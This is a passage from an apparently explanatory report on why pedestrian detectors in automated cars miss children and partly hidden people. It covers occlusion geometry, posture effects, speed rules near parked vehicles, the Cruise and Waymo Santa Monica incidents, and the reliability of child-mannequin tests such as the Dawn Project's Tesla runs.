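Brandão suggests that children are harder to detect partly because they run, play and bend down to pick things up. None of these studies labelled both age and posture, so the evidence is indirect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that miss rates differ between postures. When they repeated their tests using only people more than 110 pixels tall, the average differences for leg position, elbow position and body orientation changed by less than 1.5 percentage points and never reversed. Posture therefore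 matters even for people who are large in the image. Nobody seems to have measured how often children are in the difficult postures.

Posture also affects a child's height in the image. A 1-metre child who crouches to 60 centimetres is 30 pixels tall at 20 metres with the camera described above. That is below the 50-pixel minimum for the reasonable subset, so a test on that subset wouldn't count a failure to detect her.

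**Closeness to adults.** A small child on a pavement is usually next to a parent. One might expect non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping boxes, to remove the child's box and keep the parent's. The geometry makes this unlikely. Suppose the child stands directly in front of the adult and both boxes have the same proportions. The child's box then lies entirely inside the adult's, and their IoU is simply the ratio of their areas:

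IoU = (1 ÷ 1.75)² ≈ 0.33

Non-maximum suppression is commonly set to delete a box only when its IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds 0.5, so the child's box would remain. The detector could still fail earlier, by producing one box for parent and child together and none for the child alone. None of these studies measured how often that happens. A child partly hidden by an adult or a parked car is a separate problem.

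The clearest test of whether size explains the gap would compare children and adults of equal pixel height. None of these studies does this, though the three distance groups used by Pathiraja and colleagues come closest. The test wouldn't require new images, because Li and colleagues have published their age labels. Another team could sort the same people into bands by height, such as 50 to 70 pixels and 70 to 100, and compare the miss rates of children and adults within each band. If the gap vanished, size would explain it. If the 591 children were split evenly into five bands, each would hold about 118, enough to reveal a gap of 20 percentage points but probably not one of 5.

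Comparing children and adults at equal pixel height would slightly favour the children. A 1.75-metre adult who looks as tall in the image as a 1-metre child is 1.75 times as far away, so there is more haze in between and more chance that something hides part of the body. If detectors still missed children more often, that would be stronger evidence that pixel height alone does not explain the gap.

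On present evidence, children's smaller size is probably the largest cause. This explanation follows from the geometry, and both the experiment with image sizes and the simulation support it. But nobody has shown that size accounts for the whole 20-point gap, and the case against scarce training data as a cause depends largely on mirrored pictures.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

The newest of the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, YOLOX, dates from 2021, and newer models might do better. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which describes a camera system for finding working children, reports that a recent YOLO model, YOLO26, is trained with a method designed to help it detect small objects, and that its reported gains are mostly on small objects and dense scenes. If children are missed mainly because of their size, these gains should narrow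 the gap between children and adults. However, the paper also cites recent studies as confirming that children are still harder to detect.

It is unknown whether the gap in miss rates between children and adults has narrowed since 2021, because recent papers don't report the rates needed to check. *Enhancing YOLOv11n for Reliable Child Detection in Noisy Surveillance Footage* (2026) starts from daycare images with labels for both children and adults, but its training data keep only the children. That is reasonable for building a child detector, but it rules out a comparison with adults. Khoshkdahan and colleagues included two sizes of YOLOv12, a 2025 model, but compared postures, not ages. In the older results, the more accurate detectors had the larger relative gaps, which is a reason to check newer ones.

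### Detecting a child, recognising a child and stopping

News reports about "problems detecting children" can refer to any of three failures. The detector may not report a child as a person, the car may detect a person without recognizing that the person is a child, or it may recognize the child and still fail to stop. The discussion so far covers only the first.

Recognising that someone is a child is difficult in itself. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and Redmiles, 2025) tested three ways of telling whether an image shows a child, using 10,000 captioned images. The best method identified 75.3% of the images with children. The study was aimed at moderating online content, and its images include drawings and other fictional depictions, so the figure doesn't apply to detecting children on roads. It does show that a system can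 fail to recognise a child even when the child is the main subject of the picture.

A car can brake for a child without recognising her as a child. Recognising her as one is useful earlier, while she is still on the pavement, because children are more likely than adults to run into the road and the car can slow down as a precaution. Slowing down makes a late detection less dangerous. At 30 km/h instead of 50, the stopping distance is about 9 metres instead of 21, on the same assumptions as before, and a 1-metre child at 9 metres is about 110 pixels tall, more than twice as tall as at 21 metres. A detector can't tell the car which pedestrians are children if its training labels merge them with adults, as in the nuScenes detection task, and the fault then lies in the task's specification.

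The best-known case from a commercial fleet involves Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In November 2023, The Intercept published an investigation based on internal Cruise documents. According to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, the documents showed that Cruise knew its cars had problems detecting children but kept the cars on the road. In one test drive, the software recognised a dummy the size of a small child, but the car still hit it at 28 mph.

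The car had recognised the dummy, but whether its response failed depends on how far away the dummy was at that point. At 28 mph, or 12.5 metres per second, a car with the same delay and brakes as before needs about 17 metres to stop. The response failed if the software recognised the dummy at 30 metres, but at 10 metres recognition would have come too late for any response to prevent the collision. The Daily Beast doesn't give the distance. Cruise's cars also used lidar and radar, so even late recognition would not have been a failure of the cameras alone.

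Cruise replied that its cars might collide with a child about once in every 300 million miles. Its fleet had driven only a small fraction of that distance, so the figure must have been an estimate. To show from driving experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate was no higher, the cars would have had to drive about 900 million miles without hitting a child. Such an estimate depends on assumptions about how often children appear in front of the cars and how reliably the cars detect them, and the documents cast doubt on that reliability.

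Cruise's dealings with regulators are another reason for caution about its own account. In October 2023, a month before the investigation appeared, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman about 20 feet after another driver had struck her. California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

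## Partly hidden people, postures and clothing

Parked cars hide small children more easily than adults, but partly hidden adults are also common. In the European street images that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, a given joint, such as a knee or a shoulder, was out of sight in an average of 39% of pedestrians. Detectors miss partly hidden people much more often than people in full view. They also miss people in some postures more often than in others, even when nothing blocks the view.

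### How hiding part of a body causes a miss

Suppose a parked car hides a woman from the waist down. The detector's score for "person" depends on the patterns its backbone finds, and the patterns for legs and feet are missing. Her head and torso might score 0.4 where her whole body would have scored 0.9, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then discard the detection.

The box causes a second problem. Annotators of the EuroCity Persons images estimated the full extent of partly hidden people, so the correct box for this woman runs down to her hidden feet, and its lower half contains a car door. A detector trained on such labels has to recognise a person from a box that is half car. If it draws a box around only the visible part, the evaluation may count her as missed. With 40% of her height hidden, a perfect box around the rest has an IoU of 0.6 with the full box, which is a match.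 With 60% hidden, the IoU is 0.4 and she counts as missed, although the detector found her. A car could still brake for her, but a system that judges distance from the bottom edge of the box would place her too far away.

Non-maximum suppression can also delete one of two people who overlap. For two boxes of equal size and width w, with one shifted sideways by a distance d, the overlap is

IoU = (w − d) ÷ (w + d)

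This exceeds 0.5 whenever d is less than a third of w. When a couple cross the road side by side, one is behind the other from the driver's point of view, so their boxes may be only a few pixels apart and the detector reports one person. This is harmless as long as they stay together, because the car brakes for either of them, but it becomes dangerous if one stops and the other walks on. The tracker then has to start tracking one of them with no history, even though that person has been in view all along.

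### Which hidden joints matter most

Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how hiding each part of the body affects detection. In their images, every pedestrian more than 60 pixels tall had 17 marked points, from the ankles to the nose, each labelled visible or hidden. They tested five pedestrian detectors and two sizes of YOLOv12, a general-purpose model. They also tested the smaller YOLOv12 after fine-tuning it (training it further) on CityPersons. For each point, they compared the miss rate for people with that point hidden with the rate for people with it visible.

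At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding a joint in the lower body (hip, knee or ankle) raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average. The average increase was 12.2 points for the shoulders, elbows and wrists and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose. Hiding a knee or an ankle had the largest effect, about 23 points each, compared with about 18 for a hip.

The detectors differed greatly, as these results at the same threshold show:

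| Detector | Missed overall | Extra misses with left ankle hidden (points) | Extra misses from the side compared with from behind (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | 11.7 | 4.8 |
| YOLOv12-X | 18.9% | 32.9 | 2.8 |
| YOLOv12-S | 19.8% | 32.7 | 3.7 |
| YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned | 22.9% | 20.9 | 7.9 |
| CSP | 25.1% | 16.8 | 10.1 |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | 28.7 | 9.8 |
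| MGAN | 41.9% | 31.8 | 9.2 |
| Average | 22.5% | 22.7 | 6.3 |

If ankles were hidden about as often as the average joint, these figures imply that the average detector missed roughly 14% of people whose left ankle was visible and 36% of those whose left ankle was hidden. For Cascade R-CNN, the estimates are about 3% and 9%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe Cascade R-CNN as the least biased of the eight detectors, which is true in percentage points, but hiding an ankle roughly tripled its miss rate, so it was no better than average in relative terms.

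These figures don't quite show that detectors recognise people by their legs and hardly need the head. The study also counted a joint as hidden when the person's own body was in front of it, so anyone walking away from the camera has a hidden nose. The detectors found people seen from behind more reliably than people facing the car, so the "hidden head" group contains many easy cases. An umbrella or a van's mirror in front of someone's face could therefore reduce detection by more than 4.7 points. Joints also tend to be hidden together. A parked car that hides an ankle usually hides the knee as well, so the 23 points for ankles are not the effect of hidden ankles alone.

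The scoring rule may explain part of the effect of hidden legs. Legs make up about half of a person's height, so a box around the visible part of someone behind a car can easily fall below an IoU of 0.5, while a box that leaves out a hidden face would still match. The YOLOv12 results fit this explanation. The general-purpose versions had the largest gaps for hidden ankles, and they were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs whose boxes enclose only the visible part of an object. Fine-tuning on CityPersons, whose boxes cover the whole estimated body, cut the smaller model's gap from 32.7 to 20.9 points, even though its overall miss rate at this threshold rose slightly.

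But fine-tuning also trained the model on many more half-hidden pedestrians, so it may simply have become better at finding them. Scoring the same outputs against boxes drawn around the visible part of each person would show how many of the misses were real. I expect a large gap would remain, because the pedestrian detectors all learned from full-body boxes and most of them still missed far more people with hidden legs.

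### Standing still, seen from the side

With 195,000 pedestrians, almost any difference between two groups is statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂ that doesn't depend on how many people were counted:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

Hidden ankles had an average effect size of about 0.55. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Posture had smaller but consistent effects, of 0.16 or less.

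- **Legs.** The detectors missed people with straight, parallel legs more often than people with bent or open legs, by 6.8 points on average. The first group are mostly standing still and the second mostly walking.
- **Elbows.** They missed people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than people with at least one elbow bent by 90 degrees or more, as when holding a phone or pushing a cart.
- **Direction.** They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera, and 6.3 points more often than people facing away.

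The result for elbows is surprising because three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, and the proportion in the training images is probably similar. If detectors simply did worst on rare postures, people with bent elbows would be harder to detect. A possible explanation for all three results, which the study didn't test, is that a person standing side-on with arms down has a narrow outline that resembles a post or a tree trunk, while a bent arm or an open stride makes a distinctive shape.

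Someone waiting at the kerb to cross usually stands with legs together and faces across the road, so an approaching car sees them from the side. That puts them in both of the groups that are harder to detect. The study reports each posture separately, so we can't tell whether the combination is harder to detect than either one alone.

A car can't rely on getting closer to eliminate the gaps for posture and hidden joints, which barely changed among people more than 110 pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.75-metre adult is that tall in the image at about 16 metres.

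Fine-tuning made the smaller YOLOv12 model perform more consistently across leg and elbow positions, but it more than doubled the model's gap between side and back views, from 3.7 to 7.9 points. A team that tested only leg position would have seen the improvement and missed the wider gap.

### Wheelchair users and clothing

These results give reasons to worry about wheelchair users but don't include a miss rate for them. EuroCity Persons labels wheelchair users as riders, so the 195,000 pedestrians probably include very few. Six of the eight detectors were trained on CityPersons, which has no wheelchair category either. A detector that relies heavily on the outline of standing or walking legs may often miss someone whose legs are bent and partly covered by a wheel or an armrest.

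Parked cars can also hide wheelchair users more easily than standing adults. Suppose an adult's head is 1.3 metres above the ground when they sit in a wheelchair and 1.75 metres when they stand. A camera mounted high enough can see the standing person's head over a parked car 1.45 metres high, but the same car can hide the wheelchair user completely. Wheelchair users thus have the low height of a child as well as an unusual outline, and the nuScenes detection task has no class for them.

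Clothing is harder to study because annotators rarely record it. Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted a joint as hidden when an object, another pedestrian or the person's own body covered it, but they did not mention clothes in their definition. A long coat or full skirt can hide the shape of both legs even when no other object blocks the view. The results for hidden knees suggest that such clothes would cause more misses, though probably fewer than a parked car does, because the box still contains only the person.

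Reflective strips could make people harder to detect for a different reason. At night, headlights turn the strips into bright bands on a dark body. These help a human driver who knows what they are, but a detector trained on few images of people dressed this way may not connect them to a person. A fair test would change only the clothes and keep everything else the same, including the figure, the lighting and the car's speed.

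### When there was nothing to see

When a detector misses a woman whose head is visible above a parked car, that is a recognition failure, because part of her is in the image. If a van hides her completely, even a perfect detector would have nothing to recognise, and more training data wouldn't help. Whether a collision follows depends on the approaching car's speed, how far it keeps from the van and how quickly it reacts once she appears.

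The designers decide how fast the car may drive past places it can't see into, so driving too fast there is a specification failure. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, worked out what a strict rule would require. They treated every gap large enough to hide a person as if someone were in it and about to cross, and calculated the highest speed from which the car could still stop:

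v = √(t²a² + 2as) − ta

Here s is the distance to the point where the paths would cross, t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. They assumed a pedestrian moving at 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of one second, including the time before the brakes act, and braking at 6.5 metres per second squared. These assumptions are more cautious than the half-second delay and stronger braking used earlier for children.

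Now suppose a car passes a parked van with one metre to spare, and a child walks out from behind it. To keep the geometry simple, assume that she becomes visible just as she steps past the side of the van. She reaches the car's path 0.63 seconds later. What happens depends on how far away the car is when she appears:

| Car's speed | Too close for her to get in front of it | Braking cannot prevent a collision | Far enough away to stop |
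|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | under 3.5 m | 3.5 to 7.9 m | over 7.9 m |
| 30 km/h | under 5.2 m | 5.2 to 13.7 m | over 13.7 m |
| 50 km/h | under 8.7 m | 8.7 to 28.7 m | over 28.7 m |

If the car is closer than the first distance, its front passes before she reaches its path, though she may still run into its side. If she appears 10 metres ahead of a car doing 30 km/h, the car covers 8.3 metres before it starts to brake and hits her at about 25 km/h. A car doing 20 km/h would stop two metres short of her. A car doing 30 km/h that reacted in half a second would also stop just short of her.

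With the one-second reaction time, slowing down shortens the dangerous stretch but never quite removes it, because the child reaches the car's path before the brakes act. Leaving more room does remove it. If d is the gap between the car and the van and u is the child's speed, the car can always stop in time when

v ≤ 2a × (d/u − t)

This gives about 12 km/h for a gap of two metres and about 41 km/h for three metres. Graubohm and colleagues cite earlier work that found a larger sideways distance to be the most important way to deal with such uncertainty. On a narrow street with oncoming traffic, the car may not have room to move over.

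Better recognition would help if the van in this example were a low car, with the child's head visible above the bonnet while the approaching car is still 20 metres away. If the detector finds her then, a car doing 30 km/h has room to slow down before she moves. If it misses her head and reports her only when she steps out at 10 metres, the car hits her at the same 25 km/h as before. This collision would also be a recognition failure, whereas only a lower speed, a wider gap or a faster reaction could have prevented the one behind the van.

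A strict rule would make driving very slow. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a street with a 30 km/h limit, where a car had to pass three parked recreational vehicles with 32.5 centimetres to spare. Under their rule, the average speed while passing fell from 8.3 to 2.9 metres per second, and the trip along the street took 29.1 seconds instead of 16.8. With worst-case assumptions, including icy roads and pedestrians who sprint, it took 76 seconds. Even the milder rule doesn't cover children who run at 10 km/h, which is faster than it assumes, or children who jump out of a stopped car.

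They conclude that the rule is unsuitable for driving. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, had also rejected worst-case assumptions as "too defensive", because a car would have to crawl even when five metres away from parked cars. Regulators offer little help with choosing a speed. European rules require an automated car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from behind something, which Graubohm and colleagues consider physically impossible in some situations. In the example above, the car doing 30 km/h slowed by only 5 km/h. The researchers argue that developers shouldn't decide alone which of these collisions are acceptable, and call for a public debate.

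That argument is strongest on an ordinary street, where a hidden child is possible but unlikely at any given gap. Near a school in the morning, the chance is much higher. German law makes a related distinction, according to Graubohm and colleagues. Drivers may generally trust other adults to obey traffic rules, but not children or adults who show clear signs of impaired judgement.

### The Santa Monica collision

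On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video from the school and the car. At about 8:30 am, the empty robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth, on the side away from the robotaxi's lane, and crossed quickly between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The robotaxi braked from 17 mph but struck her near its front-right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

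Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car "immediately detected the individual as soon as they began to emerge" from behind the SUV, and that it slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If this is right, the detector worked as it should. The girl had been hidden, so no camera on the car could have shown her earlier. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, so the case is not about cameras alone. The NTSB's account confirms the initial speed but gives neither the speed at impact nor the moment of detection.

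The point of impact makes it plausible that the robotaxi reacted quickly. The queue was on its left and the girl was hit near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width. If the gap between the car and the queue was one metre, the car was two metres wide and she was running at 10 km/h, she would have been in the open for about a second. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 6.5 metres per second squared takes about three-quarters of a second, which leaves roughly a quarter of a second to detect her and start braking. This estimate is rough because the NTSB gives neither the gap nor her exact speed. If she ran more slowly, the car took longer to react.

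The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, compared with the car's 6 mph. If both brake equally hard, that difference means the car started braking about a third of a second earlier. But the comparison covers only reactions "in this same situation", so it doesn't address whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past that queue.

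The car would probably have stopped before reaching her if it had been going a few miles per hour slower. For equally hard braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. That difference is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph, but only 15² = 225 for stopping from 15 mph. A car going 15 mph would also have travelled less far before it began braking.

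The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, so the robotaxi was well below it. But a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, and a child was no less likely to run out between cars just beyond it. Human drivers may well have been going faster, though. Riggs, who directs the Autonomous Vehicles and the City Initiative at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

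The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 28 January that includes this question of speed. According to its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the drop-off hours and the nearby school and young pedestrians. It is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and near school zones, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the collision.

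According to the notice, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB found a queue of cars waiting at a stop sign. The difference affects how predictable the danger was. It is normal for a child to get out of a queuing car at a school in the morning, but the model by Graubohm and colleagues leaves out this case, among others. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. That may affect legal responsibility, but a robotaxi company should expect children to do this.

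NHTSA also asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify school zones, children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers are blank. The answers would show whether the cars slow down for children specifically or only for pedestrians in general.

Neither agency has announced a conclusion, and the NTSB says all aspects of the crash remain under investigation. NHTSA has since opened a separate inquiry into whether Waymo's software update stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also mentions the Santa Monica investigation but reports no outcome.

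## Mannequins as stand-ins for people in road tests

Nobody can restage the Santa Monica collision with a real child, so engineers, regulators and campaigners use mannequins. In Cruise's own test drive, its car recognised a child-sized dummy and still hit it. Since 2022, campaigners have also published videos of Teslas knocking down child-sized mannequins. Viewers may be right to conclude that the cars would hit a child too, but that conclusion depends on assumptions that are hard to check from a video.

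### From a mannequin to a child

Suppose a car hits a child-sized mannequin in a test. It follows that the car would also have hit a child if four things are true:

1. The mannequin resembles a child to the car's sensors.
2. It moves as a child might.
3. The function under test is switched on and in control of the car.
4. The makers intend the system to handle this situation.

A mannequin can look convincing to a person and still produce different sensor readings from a human body. A foam figure, for instance, reflects less radar energy.

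The way a mannequin moves affects the test in two ways. Some detectors use the swing of the legs to recognise a pedestrian, so a figure that slides across the road on stiff legs may be harder for them to identify. The movement also determines how much time the car has to react. If someone pulls a mannequin into the road two metres ahead of a moving car, any car will hit it, as it would a child in the same position, so the collision is not evidence of how well the detector works.

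The third condition is not met if the driver forgot to switch the function on or is pressing the accelerator, which overrides automatic braking in many cars. The fourth is not met if, for example, the software relies on maps that don't cover the race track used for the test. A collision outside the system's intended limits can still matter, because children may run into the road there too. But the fault may then be in the specification, and the test is weaker evidence of how the system performs within those limits.

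A car may also pass a mannequin test but fail to stop for a child if the mannequin is easier to detect than the child.

### How official targets imitate people

Standards bodies have tried to satisfy the first two conditions by specifying mannequins built to look like people to a car's sensors. SAE International's J3116, *Active Safety Pedestrian Test Mannequin Recommendation* (2023), covers one adult and one child mannequin for tests of systems that use cameras, lidar or radar. ISO 19206-2 (2018) describes mannequins of an average-sized man walking and a child of six or seven running.

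Many of the requirements go back to work for Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings. Lemmen, Stoll and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Pedestrian Targets for Use in Autonomous Emergency Brake System Testing*, describe how carmakers, suppliers and test organisations agreed on a first set:

| Sensor | What it responds to | What the target needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | outline, posture, contrast with the background | legs apart, loose shirt and trousers in different colours, shoes |
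| Lidar and other near-infrared sensors | how strongly surfaces reflect infrared light | 40–60% reflectivity for skin and clothes, 20–50% for hair |
| Radar | how much radio energy comes back | a reflection as strong as a person's, spread over the whole body |
| Thermal camera | heat | skin at about 32°C |

Radar was the hardest to imitate, because little was known about how people reflect it. Two volunteers therefore stood on a turntable in a European Commission laboratory in Italy while researchers measured their reflections from every side. Engineers express the strength of a reflection as a radar cross-section, usually in decibels relative to one square metre (dBsm):

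area in square metres = 10^(dBsm ÷ 10)

The volunteers' radar cross-section averaged −4.5 dBsm (about 0.35 square metres) in one of the two frequency bands that car radars use and −5.5 dBsm (about 0.28 square metres) in the other. Clothing changed the result considerably. In the higher band, one volunteer reflected nearly twice as much in a thick raincoat as in a cotton shirt.

A dummy has to match more than a person's average radar reflection. The researchers also measured two foam dummies. One had a few pieces of aluminium tape, and its reflection fluctuated as it turned, which could make a radar lose track of it. The other wore a suit of fabric and aluminium, so its whole surface reflected the signal, much as a person's body does. Lemmen and colleagues recommended the suit, though nobody had yet measured children.

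A camera may pick up the rod or ropes used to suspend and move a target, and the software may then classify the target and its supports together as something other than a person. A gap between the feet and the road can also interfere with detection, so one group limited it to 15 millimetres.

Euro NCAP's official pedestrian targets now have moving legs. *A Generalised Approach to Active Pedestrian Safety Testing* (Doric, 2017) describes targets with a motor on each side of the hips, lower legs that swing freely, and arms that don't move. The adult and child targets both wear a black long-sleeved T-shirt and blue trousers. ISO recommends nearly the same outfit. It makes arm movement optional, but requires any leg movement to match a real pedestrian's.

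Real pedestrians vary much more than this. Doric cites research in which only 35% of pedestrians crossed the street in a straight line, and he designed a more flexible dummy, driven by artificial muscles, to copy recorded human movements. A child can also be much shorter than the child target in the early specifications, which was 1.2 metres tall. At the same distance, an 85-centimetre toddler appears about 30% shorter in the image than the target, so a car that stops for the target in time may detect the toddler too late.

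### Do cars respond to dummies as they do to people?

Lemmen and colleagues describe a workshop in Germany in July 2012 where engineers tested 12 dummies, five of them child-sized, with 16 vehicles that had various combinations of cameras, radar and other sensors. All the dummies wore the same jeans and shirts. The engineers watched the sensor readings and rated each dummy from 1, if the response was very similar to the response to a human, to 4, if it was not comparable.

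The dummies that came closest to the specifications scored best, and a walking posture with the legs apart helped most. The vehicles tended to recognise the child dummies less well than the adult ones. The child dummies may have been poorer imitations, or the vehicles may have had the same difficulty with small figures that detectors have with real children, but the scores don't show which.

This is useful but not strong evidence that a well-made dummy can stand in for a person. The marks were subjective, the systems are now very old, and the researchers didn't control the background well. Vehicles sometimes recognised the same dummy early in one place and late in another, apparently because of what was behind it.

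A better comparison would be safe and fairly cheap. A parked car could record a child and a dummy of the same height, in the same clothes, moving along the same route. Engineers could compare the detector's scores for the two at each distance, and repeat the test with other children and backgrounds. Even a live braking test is possible with adults. Doric's thesis includes a photograph of one that the German motoring club ADAC carried out with a stuntman.

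Without such a comparison, a test can mislead in either direction. A system might detect people but ignore a dummy, which would make the car look more dangerous than it is. This could happen if the system's training data labelled shop mannequins as background, or if the dummy's stiff limbs or weak radar reflection made it harder to detect. This error is a particular worry with home-made mannequins, because nobody has checked them against a specification.

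The opposite error is more likely with official targets. In *Testing predictive automated driving systems*, Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022) warn that manufacturers can overfit their systems to known test scenarios, so that the systems perform better in those scenarios than in traffic. Track tests make this easy because they are repeatable. If engineers know that the target will wear a black top and blue trousers and cross at a right angle, they can adjust the system until it stops every time. The score doesn't reflect how the system would respond to a girl in a yellow raincoat who changes direction halfway.

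Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues used a dummy whose head turned towards the car before the dummy crossed. Their software found the dummy's facial features, treated the turn as eye contact, and used it as a signal to start braking earlier. A real child may not look at the car at all, though, while the dummy always turned its head when it was supposed to.

### Luminar's lidar demonstrations

In January 2022, the lidar maker Luminar staged a comparison during CES, a large technology show. *This Tesla Model Y Dummy Crash Shows Exactly Why LIDAR Matters* (Stumpf, 2022) reports that a Lexus fitted with lidar avoided a child-sized dummy, but a Tesla Model Y hit it. Jalopnik's *Watch Teslas And Audis And Other Cars Smack Into Fake Kids* describes similar collisions involving Audis. These demonstrations tested automatic emergency braking, not Tesla's more advanced driving software.

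Luminar had an interest in the result because it was selling the sensor that the losing car lacked. But Tesla was also Luminar's largest customer in the first quarter of 2024, according to Optics & Photonics News.

The comparison also favoured lidar because the target was a dummy. Lidar measures the distance to any solid object, so a car that uses it can stop for a dummy without recognising it as a person. A car that relies on cameras may first have to classify the dummy as a person, and any difference between the dummy and a child makes that harder. The Lexus's success is therefore a good argument for having a second kind of sensor, but weaker evidence that the Tesla would have missed a child.

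Luminar repeated the demonstration a year later. According to MarketWatch (2023), its chief executive sat in the back of a Tesla and told the driver to "floor it" towards the dummy. The car reached about 40 mph and hit the dummy. If the driver was still pressing the accelerator when the car should have braked, the test does not meet the third condition.

### The Dawn Project and the argument over 2022

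The best-known mannequin tests come from the Dawn Project, a campaign group that wants the US government to ban Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but Tesla requires a driver to supervise it. The group has published at least four sets of tests:

| Date | Situation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | mannequin standing still on a race track | 3 hits in 3 runs |
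| October 2022 | mannequin pulled across a public road | repeated hits |
| February 2025 | mannequin crossing in front of a stopped school bus | hit, number of runs not given |
| June 2025 | mannequin crossing near a stopped school bus | 8 hits in 8 runs |

Dan O'Dowd founded the group and pays for it himself. He also runs Green Hills Software, which sells software to carmakers. Stumpf (2022), in *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin*, describes the company as a competitor in automated driving. In 2022 O'Dowd ran for the US Senate on a promise to get FSD banned. He told Wilkins, in *Disturbing Test Shows What Happens When Tesla Robotaxi Sees a Child Mannequin*, that he had never bet against Tesla's stock.

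*Video Claims Tesla Autopilot Repeatedly Runs Over Child Mannequin In Simple Test* (Felton, 2022) describes the first test, in which a professional driver took a 2019 Model 3 to the Willow Springs race track in California. The driver switched on FSD at 40 mph, and the car drove between two 120-yard lines of cones towards a mannequin at the end. It hit the mannequin at an average speed of 25 mph. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, as in earlier examples, the car needed about 32 metres to stop, well under the 110 metres the cones covered.

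The dispute was over whether FSD was on. The news site Electrek pointed out that the screen in the published video lacked the icon and blue path line that appear when FSD is active. The Dawn Project then released footage from inside the car that, according to Stumpf, appeared to show FSD on, and the driver signed an affidavit saying it was. Tesmanian, a Tesla fan site, reported a different objection from owners, who thought a blurred message in one clip resembled the warning that the car will not brake, which appears when a driver presses the accelerator during FSD.

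Whether the driver was pressing the accelerator is the more important question. Tesla's *Cease and Desist* (2022), a letter to O'Dowd, states that every Tesla also has automatic emergency braking. If FSD was off and nobody was pressing the accelerator, that system should still have reacted to a figure in plain view. If the driver was pressing the accelerator, the run was not a fair test of either system. The fall from 40 to 25 mph doesn't settle the question, since a car also slows down when nobody presses any pedal.

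In the letter, Tesla called the tests misleading and "likely fraudulent", and demanded that the group withdraw the videos. It said that FSD recognises children and, "when utilized properly", reacts to prevent or mitigate a collision. As evidence, it cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, in which a 2022 Model 3 and a 2022 Model Y avoided child dummies that crossed the road. Those results are evidence that Teslas can detect at least some child-sized figures. But Tesla presented them as ratings of emergency braking, so they don't show how FSD behaves.

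Tesla owners ran their own tests with home-made mannequins. Stumpf reports that some cars avoided the figure and others hit it. These mixed results suggest that the outcome depended on details of the set-up, perhaps including the mannequin, and that a single video of either result proves little.

In October 2022, the Dawn Project answered two of the objections. It moved the test to a public road, where missing map data was a less plausible excuse. On each run, the driver also showed the camera that FSD was on. The mannequin moved this time, too.

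### Eight runs past a school bus

In February 2025, The Dawn Project (2025) reported that version 13 of FSD drove past a stopped school bus and hit a child mannequin crossing in front of it. On 12 June, ten days before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, the group repeated the test there with journalists watching. It worked with Tesla Takedown, which organises protests against Tesla, and ResistAustin, a local group.

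A school bus stood on a quiet street with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, so traffic had to stop. According to The Austin Chronicle, a member of The Dawn Project had borrowed a Model Y through Tesla's test-drive scheme, and he sat in the driver's seat without touching the brakes or the wheel. The car drove past the bus, and a volunteer moved a child-sized mannequin into its path. The Dawn Project (2025) reports that the car hit the mannequin in all eight runs.

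People argued less this time about whether FSD was on. In *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, Dnistran (2025) notes that the videos show that the driver stayed off the pedals and the system remained engaged. Critics objected instead that no human could have stopped in time, or that the car might be able to tell a dummy from a child.

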